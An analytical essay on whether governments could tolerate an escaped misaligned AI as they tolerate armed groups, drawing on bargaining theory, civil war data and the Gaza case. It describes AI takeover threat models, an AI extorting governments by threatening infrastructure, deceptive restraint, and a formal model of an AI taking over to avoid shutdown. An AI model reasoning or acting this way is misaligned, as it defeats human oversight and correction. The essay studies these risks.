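# Could a misaligned AI be tolerated as states tolerate armed groups?

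## What would it mean to tolerate a misaligned AI?

Many states have lived for years beside armed groups that they could not destroy, or could have destroyed only with losses they were unwilling to accept. An armed group is an organisation outside the state that has its own means of violence, such as an insurgency or a militia. Political scientists have a fairly developed account of how these arrangements work, and researchers have recently applied theories of war to artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. If one were running beyond human control, and removing it looked slow, damaging or uncertain to succeed, a government might consider tolerating it, which would mean leaving it alone on certain conditions. Such an arrangement could begin and still not last, because it is stable only when neither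 side gains by ending it, now or at any later point it can foresee.

### What states do when they tolerate an armed group

Tolerance is a government's choice to let a hostile or independent actor keep operating, within limits, instead of trying to destroy it. In *Armed Politics and the Study of Intrastate Conflict*, the political scientist Paul Staniland (2017) sorts relations between a state and an armed group into alliance, limited cooperation and military hostilities. These "armed orders" end in either collapse or incorporation. Elimination is therefore one way the relationship can end, and a government can fight a group for years without seriously trying to eliminate it. The *Introduction* (2021) to his later book, *Ordering Violence*, separates total war from containment and keeps limited cooperation and alliance as the other categories. Tolerance includes containment and limited cooperation.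 It excludes total war, as well as a peace deal that absorbs the group into the state, because the group is then no longer an independent actor. It also excludes alliance, which leaves the group intact but involves much more than putting up with it.

Containment is the harsher form of toleration. Staniland's *Militias, Ideology, and the State* (2015) describes a government settling on a level of unrest that it can accept politically and using force when the group exceeds it. Commanders often avoid killing the group's leaders, for fear of escalation. Officials come to accept a certain amount of violence as part of governing. The National Interest's *The Future of Violence in Afghanistan* adds that state forces let insurgents know where the red lines are and retaliate when insurgents cross them. This is the part of containment that most resembles a bargain, though it requires no signed agreement.

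Limited cooperation can be more formal. The Naga insurgency in northeast India turned violent in the early 1950s. Two rival factions signed ceasefires with the central government in 1997 and 2001, after decades of fighting. Waterman (2020), in *Counterinsurgents’ use of force and “armed orders” in Naga Northeast India*, finds that the ceasefires changed the character of the conflict without bringing a durable peace much closer. The factions kept operating, relations stayed tense and sometimes violent, and the rules on where either side could use force remained ambiguous.

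In an interview, *Paul Staniland* (Putz, 2022), Staniland argued that nationalist ideology strongly influences which armed groups a government tolerates, because it shapes which ones officials see as deeply threatening and which as "tolerable even if unsavory". A government may suppress a weak militia whose goals offend the official idea of the nation while leaving a stronger one alone. His evidence comes from South and Southeast Asia, and nobody knows how well it applies to AI. If it does apply, a misaligned AI is at a disadvantage, since the public would by definition reject its goals. But people can tolerate goals they reject. They might tolerate a system that sought only to keep running on a few thousand processors, though probably not one that sought a say in who governs.

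### An AI that offers restraint

Suppose an AI system, or a group of copies of one system, runs on computers that its developer does not control. These could be servers rented under false names, hijacked machines, or perhaps hardware whose owner takes payment without asking who the customer is. The system can damage infrastructure, for instance by disrupting a power grid or a payments network, and offers not to if the government leaves it alone. The government could refuse and try to shut the system down. It would then have to find every copy, take offline machines that other people depend on, and endure whatever damage the system did in the meantime. Or the government could accept, and let the system keep a certain amount of computing power as long as it did not attack or spread further.

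Some conditions for tolerating a misaligned AI already exist. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment. AI agents did the last two in 2026, while he calls full escape hypothetical but perhaps nearby. He also points out that ordinary cybercrime, viruses and worms cause trillions of dollars in damage a year and that societies largely manage. That is tolerance of a sort, but it involves no bargain, because agreeing to leave a computer worm alone does not reduce the damage it does.

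An offer of restraint can work only if the system can anticipate what a government will do and adjust its own conduct. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein that applies the theory of war to AI, considers only systems that can reason strategically in this way, have goals in conflict with humanity's, and have roughly human-level power. Such a system could be one agent, a "swarm of identical, less powerful agents", or something like a corporation or government made up of different AIs. Goldstein holds that its form matters less than the structure of the game it is playing.

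A bargain with a misaligned AI may be harder to strike if the AI exists as many copies, because a promise from one copy is worth something only if the others keep it. Humans have the same difficulty, since the copies can be in several countries and one government's promise does not bind another. Even a single country can be divided over a bargain. Waterman recounts how India agreed to a Naga ceasefire "without territorial limits" in 2001 and quickly reversed the decision under pressure from the governments and civil society organisations of three neighbouring Indian states.

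### The bargaining range

The usual starting point for thinking about such deals is the political scientist James Fearon's model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting causes losses on both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever result a war would produce and keep what it would have destroyed.

Suppose everything in dispute between a state and a misaligned AI is a prize worth 1. The prize might be control over a stock of computers and the networks around them. If they fought, the state would win with probability 0.8. The winner would take the whole prize, but each side would suffer losses from the fighting equivalent to 0.1 of the prize.

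Fighting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the state, so it prefers any division that gives it more than 0.7. Fighting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the AI, so it prefers any division that leaves it more than 0.1, meaning the state gets less than 0.9. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the state between 0.7 and 0.9 to fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, if the state wins with probability p, and fighting reduces the state's payoff by c and the AI's by k, the range runs from p − c to p + k and has width c + k.

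A state that insisted on complete shutdown would be demanding the whole prize, worth 1. With these numbers the AI would fight, because fighting is worth 0.1 to it and shutdown is worth nothing. Leaving the AI 0.15 of the prize would avoid the fight and give the state 0.85, more than the 0.7 it could expect from war.

Goldstein uses the same logic but models the costs a little differently. He assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes what remains. The state then wants at least p(1 − d) and the AI wants at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most the AI will let the state have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The preprint of his paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the AI's minimum, not the state's maximum.) With p at 0.8 and d at 0.2, the state's share can range from 0.64 to 0.84.

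Fearon measures each side's cost of war against the value of what is at stake, so a side with little to gain from winning has a high cost even if it expects hardly any damage. That fits the way governments treat insurgencies in remote districts. Removing an AI could also be costly in the ordinary sense. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, and quotes a security executive who likens a universal off switch to shutting down the internet globally. He was talking about all AI systems at once, though, and hunting a single escaped system might cost much less. A government that saw the AI as a threat to everything it values would also have a great deal to gain from winning, which would lower its relative cost. If the state's cost fell from 0.1 to 0.02, it would accept nothing below 0.78.

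Fearon needs three assumptions to show that a bargaining range always exists, and he considers none of them especially demanding for states. They seem less likely to hold with a misaligned AI.

- There is one true probability of victory, and both sides know that there is. They can still disagree about what it is. If the state puts its chance at 0.8 while the AI puts its own at 0.5, the state holds out for 0.7 and the AI for 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from.
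- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon compares a leader who does to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many have existed. State leaders normally want to keep what they have. An AI's attitude to risk would depend on how its training turned out, and there is no similar record to go by.
- The parties can divide the prize finely. Computing time, electricity and money divide very well. Whether the system may exist at all does not. Fearon's reply to cases like that is that side-payments and links to other issues can usually create a middle ground, and an AI permitted to run under a cap on its computing power would be one.

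Two sides can still go to war when a bargaining range exists. Fearon traces wars between rational states mainly to two things: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. The model above also treats the chance of victory as fixed, but a change in that chance over time can undo a bargain that both sides would accept today.

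### Why the question arises only for a middle range of power

A weak AI raises no question of tolerance, because the state can remove it. Suppose the state would win a fight with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.01 of the prize in the fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.98 to the state. The AI would still lose 0.1 in the fighting, which is more than its 0.01 chance of winning is worth, so even shutdown is no worse for it than resisting. The state can therefore demand the whole prize and has almost no reason to settle for less.

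The question also doesn't arise if the AI is far stronger than the state. Goldstein argues that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the losses from fighting fall away as the gap in power grows. Strictly, only the stronger side's losses fall away, but those are the ones that affect how much the weaker side can extract. If the state would win with probability 0.01, and fighting would lose the AI 0.001 of the prize whoever won, the AI would concede at most 0.011 of the prize. A bargaining range still exists in theory, but it offers humans only about one per cent of what is in dispute. If they got more than that, it would be because of what the AI happened to want, and would have very little to do with their ability to fight.

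An AI between these extremes can inflict losses on those who try to remove it, but it also risks losses of its own in a fight. Goldstein places systems of human-level power in this range and says they could carry out cyberattacks, chemical and biological terrorism, and drone attacks. He calls the range wide, though nobody has measured it. Whether a system falls within it depends on more than how much damage the system can do. An AI that could do only modest damage might still qualify if its copies were so scattered that finding them all was not worth the effort, much as a small armed band in difficult terrain can outlast an army with far better weapons.

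### Four supposed differences

Governments have often tolerated armed groups in that middle range. Whether this record is relevant to AI depends on four supposed differences between AI and armed groups, each of which concerns a different part of the bargain.

Many armed groups have limited aims, such as autonomy for a province, and can be satisfied with a share of what they are fighting for. An AI might have a goal that more resources always advance, so that it never has enough. Armed groups also depend on a population for recruits, money, shelter and legitimacy. Those people suffer when fighting resumes, so the group has more to lose from war. An AI might not depend on people in this way.

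The other two concern force. A state can kill or capture an armed group's leaders, which makes its threats somewhat effective, but copies of a program may be able to replace one another. An armed group's strength is also assumed to stay roughly the same from year to year, so that a division that suits both sides today will still suit them next year, whereas an AI's strength might grow.

Each of these contrasts is less sharp than it sounds. Some armed groups want to control the entire state. Some grow quickly, and Staniland warns that active cooperation with a militia can let it become too powerful to manage. An AI also depends at least partly on people, because it runs on hardware and electricity that they currently make and maintain.

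As of late 2026, no government is known to have tolerated an AI in this sense. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts incidents from that year in which agents exceeded their limits, but in none of them did anyone make a deal to leave the agents running. American lawmakers have been moving the other way. IT Brew reports on a July 2026 House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them, and on a Senate proposal for an "emergency button". The evidence on tolerance therefore has to come from the record of armed groups, formal models, exercises and the behaviour of current AI systems, none of which tests the arrangement directly.

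## How stable has tolerance of armed groups been?

About seven in ten civil wars that fade out without a victory or an agreement resume within ten years. An arrangement with a misaligned AI could therefore be as reliable as the typical arrangement with a tolerated armed group and still be likely to fail.

That figure is only an approximation, because nobody seems to have counted tolerated armed groups directly. Researchers have instead collected data on how civil wars stop, how long breakaway territories survive, and how South Asian governments have dealt with armed groups in their countries. Each of these subjects only partly overlaps with tolerance.

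### Wars that fade out

*How and when armed conflicts end* (Joakim Kreutz, 2010) introduced a dataset of how conflicts ended between 1946 and 2005. The dataset counts a conflict as active in any calendar year in which fighting between a government and an opponent, over territory or control of the government, kills at least 25 people. It counts the conflict as over when a year passes with fewer deaths.

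Kreutz later extended the civil war figures to 2012 in a briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS (2015), counting 357 endings in 99 countries. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, gives the constant yearly risk of renewed conflict that would produce the ten-year result.

| How the fighting ended | Cases | Share of all endings | Still at peace after ten years | Implied yearly risk |
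|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 124 | 35% | 61% | 5% |
| Peace agreement | 42 | 12% | 48% | 7% |
| Ceasefire | 45 | 13% | 47% | 7% |
| No clear outcome | 146 | 41% | 31% | 11% |

The conflicts in the bottom row are the closest to tolerance. The dispute and the armed organisation usually both remain, but at least one side avoids fighting. This is the most common kind of ending and the least durable. If the risk of renewed fighting were a constant 11% a year, half of these conflicts would resume within six years. The real risk is probably higher at first and lower later, so an arrangement that has already lasted a decade may be more likely to hold than that figure implies.

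But some of the cases in that row have little to do with tolerance. Kreutz's *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (2021), which covers a newer version of the data up to 2019, lists several reasons why deaths can fall below 25. The army may have nearly destroyed the group, which is close to a victory, or the group may be fighting its rivals, reorganising or considering talks. Kreutz doesn't record which of these happened, and he looks only at the last active year and the first inactive one. The Armed Islamic Group in Algeria therefore counts as having faded out in 2003, although it carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005 and its remaining members had joined a regional branch of al-Qaeda by 2010.

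The threshold also causes the opposite problem. A government may put up with a group that kills 40 people a year, which is containment in Staniland's sense, but this would count as a continuing conflict in Kreutz's data. The 31% is best read as a rough guide to how long a lull lasts when the group still exists.

Kreutz's IDOS paper argues against concluding from the table that governments should fight on until they win. Wars that ended in victory had lasted about six months on average, while wars that ended in a peace agreement had lasted almost five years. Only nine victories came in wars that had lasted five years or more. A government that has failed to destroy a group after several years is therefore unlikely to get the 61% result by trying harder. Its realistic options are to negotiate, keep fighting or accept a lull.

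Conflicts appear much less likely to resume when the rebels demobilise. About one in five resumed within ten years where they did. Where some rebels stayed on as militias after a peace agreement, half resumed within five years, and Kreutz reports a still higher proportion after other kinds of ending. (Elsewhere in the same paper he says that peace after a military victory held up well even when the losers kept a militia, which is hard to reconcile with this.) A group that expects peace to last is also more willing to disarm, so disarmament can't explain the whole difference. But a tolerated group keeps its weapons, so tolerance belongs with the militia cases, where conflict resumed more often.

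### Breakaway territories

Some armed groups go further and run a territory as if it were a country. Political scientists call these territories de facto states. Adrian Florea of the University of Glasgow has assembled data on all of them since 1945, and *Rebel governance in de facto states* (Florea, 2020) extended the coverage to 2016. By his definition, the separatists in a de facto state have military control of a defined territory that legally belongs to a recognised state, govern it to some degree and want independence.

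Mylonas (2019), building mostly on Florea's work, counted 25 surviving de facto states, more than ten that had disappeared and only three that had become recognised states. Roughly two thirds had therefore survived, which looks far better than the record of faded wars. But the count depends heavily on the definition, and under the conservative one used by the political scientist Pål Kolstø, only eight de facto states existed at the end of 2020. The comparison with Kreutz's percentages is also loose, because he asks whether fighting resumed, and a de facto state can survive a great deal of fighting.

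Some of the territories that disappeared were retaken by force. Tamil separatists controlled part of north-east Sri Lanka from 1984 until the army destroyed their organisation in 2009, and Russia retook Chechnya in 2000. Aceh returned to Indonesia through a peace agreement. Full recognition is rare, and even partial recognition can take decades. Somaliland has run its own affairs since 1991, but no member of the United Nations recognised it until Israel did in late 2025, according to the De Facto States Research Unit's *Overview of 2025*. Most other governments still treat it as part of Somalia.

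Florea's 2017 article *De Facto States: Survival and Disappearance* attributes these different fates mainly to four factors: military help from outside, how the separatists govern, splits within their movement, and the number of people on the government's side who can block a change of policy. His 2020 article explains that a foreign backer lowers the threat from the parent state and frees money for government. Peacekeepers sent to prevent a new war also shield the separatists from the parent state. Mylonas puts more weight on the international system, and argues that where such territories appear and whether they last depend on the number of great powers. These explanations are compatible, because great powers are often the backers.

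Some armed groups may survive because a patron protects them, rather than because the parent state tolerates them. Georgia leaves Abkhazia alone because Russia protects the separatists there, not because Georgia has decided it can live with them. Seven of Kolstø's eight cases had a patron. A misaligned AI would have similar protection only if some other government or company chose to shield it.

Nagorno-Karabakh shows how quickly such protection can end. Armenian separatists had held this part of Azerbaijan since the early 1990s, and a count of survivors in 2019 would have included it. Azerbaijan won a war there in 2020 and took the rest of the territory in September 2023. Its institutions formally dissolved on 1 January 2024, as Drobota Molina notes. Olesya Vartanyan, in the De Facto States Research Unit's *How Statelets Die*, attributes the collapse largely to the loss of outside support.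 Armenia had lost most of its army in 2020 and could no longer defend the territory. Russian peacekeepers replaced Armenia as the guarantor, but Russia wanted good relations with Azerbaijan and did not intervene when serious incidents began. Florea's point about peacekeepers evidently holds only while the country sending them is willing to act.

Vartanyan also thinks that the quality of the territory's government made almost no difference to its survival, and that its leaders waited too long to negotiate. In 2015 Russia proposed a plan under which Azerbaijan would have recovered at least some of the surrounding land. The separatist leadership obstructed it, and seriously attempted direct talks only after the 2020 defeat, when it had little left to offer. The old arrangement had seemed tolerable to the leadership for about a quarter of a century, but Azerbaijan had never accepted it and was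 waiting until it could do better.

### Which groups get tolerated

Staniland's data for *Ordering Violence* come closest to measuring tolerance, because they record how a government and a group dealt with each other rather than inferring it from death counts. They cover India, Pakistan, Myanmar and Sri Lanka over nearly seven decades. Staniland publishes them on the *Pakistan Military Project* page, where he warns that they have serious limitations and calls them a starting point for other people's research. They are more useful for studying how governments choose to treat armed groups than for estimating how long an arrangement with an AI would last.

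Some of the arrangements lasted a long time. Staniland followed five Naga groups across six decades, and the 1997 ceasefire between India and one Naga faction had held, imperfectly, for more than twenty years when Waterman wrote about it. Others failed quickly. A review of the book in Open Magazine describes Jarnail Singh Bhindranwale, a militant Sikh preacher in Punjab whom India's ruling party first treated as a useful ally against the rival Akali Dal party. He soon became an enemy, and in June 1984 the army stormed the Golden Temple in Amritsar to remove him.

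Governments tolerate armed groups selectively. They destroy some before the question of tolerance arises, so there is no record of how those groups would have behaved if left alone. They fight others to the end because they consider them too dangerous to tolerate. Waterman notes that India saw the insurgents in Jammu and Kashmir as a direct threat and gave them very little room to negotiate. Officials were more relaxed about the tribal insurgencies in the north-east and made arrangements there that would have been "unthinkable" in Kashmir.

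Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government faces 70 groups it can't destroy quickly. It leaves alone the 40 it judges tolerable and fights the other 30. Of the 40 it tolerates, 16 (40%) stay quiet for ten years. If only 3 of the other 30 would have stayed quiet when left alone, the true rate for all 70 groups is 19 out of 70, or 27%. Anyone who looked only at the tolerated groups would expect 40%. That estimate would be much further off for a group like the 30 the government fought, for which the right figure is 10%.

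The bias could run the other way if officials are bad at judging danger. That is plausible if, as Staniland argues, ideology strongly influences which groups they see as threats. Some groups that governments crushed for offending their idea of the nation might have kept a bargain.

The danger of overestimating stability seems greater for a misaligned AI. Governments tolerated many of the groups in the record partly because they found the groups' aims bearable. A government that left an AI running because it couldn't find all the copies would not have made that judgement, and might have found the AI's aims intolerable. The relevant comparison would then be with groups that a government considered intolerable but had to live with, and there are fewer of those.

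### Gaza from 2007 to 2023

Israel's policy towards Hamas nearly fits that description. Hamas is a Palestinian Islamist movement whose 1988 founding charter called for Israel's destruction. It won the Palestinian elections of 2006 and seized the Gaza Strip from its rival, Fatah, in June 2007. Israel and Egypt then restricted the movement of people and goods across Gaza's borders. Removing Hamas would have meant reoccupying a crowded territory of some two million people, with no obvious group to govern it afterwards. Critics of Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister for most of the period, say he also found it convenient to have the Palestinians divided between two governments. He denies this.

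The arrangement was violent from the beginning. Israel and Hamas fought major rounds in the winter of 2008–09, in November 2012, in the summer of 2014 and in May 2021, and Hamas was still in power after each one. In 2014, the Israeli scholars Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir described Israel's strategy as "mowing the grass", which meant using force from time to time to reduce Hamas's capabilities without expecting to solve the conflict.

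Between rounds of fighting, Israel and Hamas exchanged concessions, usually through Egypt, Qatar or the United Nations. Hamas limited its rocket fire and often restrained smaller groups. In return, Israel eased some restrictions, for instance by letting Gaza's fishermen go further out to sea. From late 2018 it allowed Qatar to send in cash and pay for fuel, and in January 2021 Qatar pledged $360 million for the year. Israel also resumed letting significant numbers of Gazans work in Israel, with roughly 18,000 permits by 2023. Hamas sometimes obtained concessions by escalating first. The Qatari payments, for example, followed months of border protests, incendiary balloons and exchanges of fire.

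Hamas's restraint was most visible shortly before it attacked Israel in October 2023. Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, for three days in August 2022 and five days in May 2023, and Hamas stayed out both times. Many Israeli officials inferred that the damage Hamas had suffered in 2021 had deterred it, and that it now cared more about governing Gaza and keeping the money and permits coming. Days before the attack, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said in a radio interview that Hamas was being very restrained.

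Hamas meanwhile became stronger. In 2014 armed groups in Gaza fired about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells over 50 days. In May 2021 they fired more than 4,300 in 11 days, over four times as many per day. Rate of fire is a crude measure of strength because it depends on tactics as well as stocks, but the rockets' range had also grown, from about 40 kilometres in 2008 to well over 100. Israel could see the rockets, however, and its Iron Dome system shot down most of those heading for populated areas. In December 2021 it also completed a partly underground barrier around Gaza, which cost about $1.1 billion. These defences reduced the harm Israel suffered by tolerating Hamas, and probably also made the group's growth easier to ignore.

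On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers broke through the barrier between Gaza and Israel at dozens of points, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel responded with a war to destroy Hamas. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead.

The Israeli military's own inquiries, whose main results it published in February 2025, found that it had believed Hamas was deterred and uninterested in a large war. Even its worst case for a ground attack was a raid at a small number of places. Hamas had been planning something far larger for years. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year before the attack, The New York Times reported in November 2023, but officials dismissed it as beyond Hamas's ability. Israel therefore failed partly because it trusted its reading of Hamas's intentions over a document that described the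 attack.

Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published a summary of its inquiry in March 2025 and admitted that it could have prevented the attack had it acted differently. It also put part of the blame on government policy, saying that the preference for quiet had let Hamas build up its forces and that Qatari money had reached the group's military wing. Netanyahu's office rejected these conclusions. Shin Bet and the military were judging themselves and had reason to spread the blame. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers appointed by the new chief of staff judged several of the military's inquiries inadequate. Israel had not set up a state commission of inquiry by the end of that year.

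Captured Hamas documents suggest that some of the restraint was deliberate deception. The New York Times reported in October 2024 on minutes of meetings at which Hamas leaders discussed an attack they had first hoped to launch in autumn 2022. They had avoided major clashes so that Israel would keep believing they wanted calm. The Israeli military, a party to the war, found the minutes, but the newspaper said it had checked their authenticity. The minutes cover only roughly the last two years of restraint, so Hamas may have been sincere about some earlier ceasefires and changed course when it concluded that restraint would never end the blockade.

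Israel learned much less from Hamas's restraint than it thought. Suppose an Israeli analyst in the summer of 2022 saw a 70% chance that Hamas was deterred and a 30% chance that it was preparing a surprise attack. A deterred Hamas might stay out of Israel's fight with Islamic Jihad with probability 0.9. A Hamas preparing a surprise attack would also want to stay out, to protect its plans, perhaps with probability 0.8. After seeing Hamas stay out, the analyst should raise the chance that it was deterred to 0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 72%. A second case of restraint in May 2023 would raise it to about 75%. These numbers are invented, but restraint is weak evidence of deterrence whenever both kinds of opponent have good reasons to show it. To tell them apart, Israel needed evidence that would differ between the two, such as what Hamas was training its fighters to do.

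The stability of an arrangement depends on whether either side would gain by ending it, so the current level of violence can be misleading in either direction. Israel and Hamas fought four rounds in Gaza between 2008 and 2021, but their arrangement survived because both sides preferred to go back to it. It ended after more than two years in which Hamas had fought no major round with Israel. By then Hamas's leaders had decided that they would gain more from attacking, and they had strong reason to hide this.

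## Could a concession satisfy an AI's aims?

Israel's concessions to Hamas made Gaza easier to govern, but they did not end the blockade, and Hamas eventually attacked. A concession can sustain a peaceful arrangement only if it gives the other side enough of what it wants. This is often possible with armed groups, because governments can grant part of what many of them are fighting for.

A state and an armed group can divide power, territory and money between them. A province can run its own schools and courts while the central government keeps the army, and two sides can draw a border in many places. Money is even easier to divide. After independence in 1960, Côte d'Ivoire moved a substantial part of its budget between regions and avoided conflict among several ethnic groups for two decades. A party of former rebels can also hold a few seats or ministries without controlling the government.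 *Politically integrating Islamist rebels entails both risks and opportunities*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, summarises a study of fourteen Islamist parties that began as rebel groups.

An issue is indivisible, in Fearon's sense, when none of the possible settlements falls inside the bargaining range. In the earlier example, a state and an AI both preferred any division that gave the state between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize to fighting. If the prize were a single object that only one of them could own, the state would get either 0 or 1, and one side would always prefer to fight. Fearon's usual remedies are side-payments and links to other issues, and Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists shared control as another. The two sides could also hold a lottery that gave the state the object with probability 0.8, which would be worth 0.8 to the state and 0.2 to the AI and so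 better for both than fighting. But the loser would then have to hand over the object, and might prefer to fight for it.

Whether an issue is indivisible depends largely on the aims of the people who claim it, and rarely on the physical object in dispute. A border ran through Jerusalem from 1949 to 1967, so the city can be divided. It is hard to divide by agreement because many Israelis and Palestinians don't regard part of it as an acceptable substitute for the whole.

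### Groups with religious or transnational aims

Many recent armed groups don't obviously have bounded aims, meaning aims that some amount of territory, money or power would satisfy. The usual contrast between armed groups and AI assumes that armed groups do have such aims. According to Oxford Research Group's *The New New Civil Wars*, most of the radical Islamist groups fighting in civil wars since 2003 had transnational aims. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that the American Confederacy and the Nationalists in Spain both accepted a world of separate states and wanted to control one of them. What she calls religionist rebels may reject that system altogether, although she doubts that they threaten it in the long term. Control of a province or ministry probably wouldn't satisfy rebels who reject the system.

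In *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies*, Nilsson and Svensson (2021) compared civil wars fought over self-proclaimed Islamist aspirations with other civil wars around the world. The Islamist wars were significantly less likely to end, and those that did end were more likely to resume.

This comparison doesn't show that concessions fail when aims are unlimited, because it doesn't separate limited aims from unlimited ones. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines an Islamist demand as any explicit call at the start of a conflict for a greater role for Islam in society. That definition covers both a group that wants religious courts in one province and a group that wants a worldwide caliphate.

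Nilsson and Svensson also offer another explanation for their result. They argue that rebels and governments in these wars may both receive support from abroad, and that nobody knows how much will arrive, so each side is unsure how strong the other is. In Fearon's terms, this is an information problem, and it could prevent a deal even if both sides had modest aims.

Svensson's *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?* (2015) reports on a wider project that concluded that Islamist conflicts are "not intrinsically different" from others. The project attributes their persistence mainly to governments treating them as a counter-terrorism problem and to the groups' links with networks such as al-Qaeda. Religion is rarely the main issue in peace negotiations, and once the parties agree on how to handle it, they can bargain over the rest. Tarr's dissertation on the risk of renewed conflict between 1980 and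 2006 did find that indivisible territory made religious conflicts more likely to resume, but only where the role of religion in government was the fundamental question.

Some groups have settled for much less than they first demanded. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines originally fought for an independent Islamic state. It signed a peace agreement in 2014, and in 2019 its leader became chief minister of a new autonomous region.

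A group's declared aims are thus a poor guide to what it will accept, but part of the reason may not apply to AI. Svensson reports that wars between rival world-views tend to end when armed mobilisation loses momentum among the wider population. The leaders' ideology may be as ambitious as ever by then, but fewer people are willing to fight for it.

### Why an AI might never have enough

An AI with an insatiable goal would always try to acquire more resources, but the standard argument for expecting this behaviour applies to ordinary goals too. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources almost regardless of what their designers built them to do. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed this idea under the name instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different final goals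 have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, because energy, computers and continued existence help achieve nearly any goal. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paperclips would both benefit from another data centre.

An AI may not be satisfied even if its goal has an obvious end point. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has reason to keep checking and to acquire more computers and better sensors to reduce its doubt. This is a good argument that the AI would take resources it could get easily and safely, but a weaker argument that it would start a war. If it were already 99% sure it had succeeded, more checking could add at most one percentage point to its confidence, which would not justify a fight with a 5% chance of destroying the paperclips.

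Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in models with a certain structure, most possible goals lead an ideal agent to keep its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so the result may not apply to the goals that trained systems end up with. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later extended the result to trained agents, under simplifying assumptions.

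An AI with an insatiable goal could still accept a bargain. The AI in the earlier example wanted the entire prize but would have accepted 0.15 of it.

### Why it might settle for less

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, has used this kind of reasoning to argue that misaligned AIs would probably compromise with people. In online discussions he has pointed out that standard economic models of war don't predict war as the normal outcome, even though they treat the parties' interests as entirely separate. Preparing a takeover would also be dangerous, since any ally could expose the plan. An AI that could own property and sell its labour might do better by earning money and buying what it wanted.

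In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, published in December 2024, Barnett proposed giving AIs legal freedoms so that they would have less reason to deceive people and could pursue their goals openly. He doesn't regard compromise as certain, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

Barnett is right that a bargaining range doesn't depend on shared values. But an AI's values affect what it would accept, and it could demand a very large concession. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical system with a 99.9% chance of taking over that demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest. Humans might be wise to agree, but the AI would then be tolerating them.

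An AI's goal affects how large a guaranteed share of the disputed resources it would demand instead of fighting for all of them. Suppose that the loser of a fight would get nothing and that fighting would do no damage. If twice the resources were always twice as good for the AI, it would demand a share equal to its chance of winning. It would accept less if it had a bounded goal, such as one that needed only 10% of the resources.

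Diminishing returns would also lower the price. The AI might always benefit from more resources but need four times as many to do twice as well, in which case the value of a share is its square root. Aversion to risk would have a similar effect even if the AI could put every additional resource to equally good use. It might, for instance, value an uncertain gain at half its average. (Economists often treat diminishing returns and risk aversion as the same thing, since both lead people to refuse fair gambles, but in an AI they could have different causes.)

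| The AI's goal | Smallest share it would accept with a 20% chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the resources are twice as good | 20% | 80% |
| 10% of the resources are enough | 2% | 8% |
| Four times the resources are twice as good | 4% | 64% |
| Uncertain gains count for half their average | 10% | 40% |

With a 20% chance of winning, none of these AIs would require a very large concession. The bounded goal makes the biggest difference when the AI is strong. A government could give the AI with that goal the full 10% it needs, and it would then gain nothing by fighting, even if it were certain to win. An AI with an insatiable goal would always have something left to fight for, so the concession needed to keep it from fighting would grow as it became stronger.

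These figures are based on a guaranteed share, but a government that tolerates an AI can change its mind. Risk aversion might then make an AI more willing to fight, if it thought it would be safer in control than at the mercy of the next government.

### When fear of shutdown is a reason to fight

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies an AI that would fight only to avoid being switched off. The AI earns one unit of reward in every period that it operates. Humans shut it down with probability p in each period, and it earns nothing afterwards. It values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1. The AI can instead take over at the start. It then gives up the first period's reward and incurs a penalty C, but the takeover always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

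Remaining under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to this AI. Taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. It therefore gains by fighting when

C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a shutdown risk p of 0.01 per period, remaining under control is worth about 50 units to the AI, and a takeover with no losses is worth 99. The AI would therefore fight unless its losses from fighting exceeded about 49 units. With γ at 0.9 and p at 0.1, that threshold falls to about 3.7. An AI with γ at 0.5 cares so little about the future that it would not fight even if takeover involved no losses and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown in every period.

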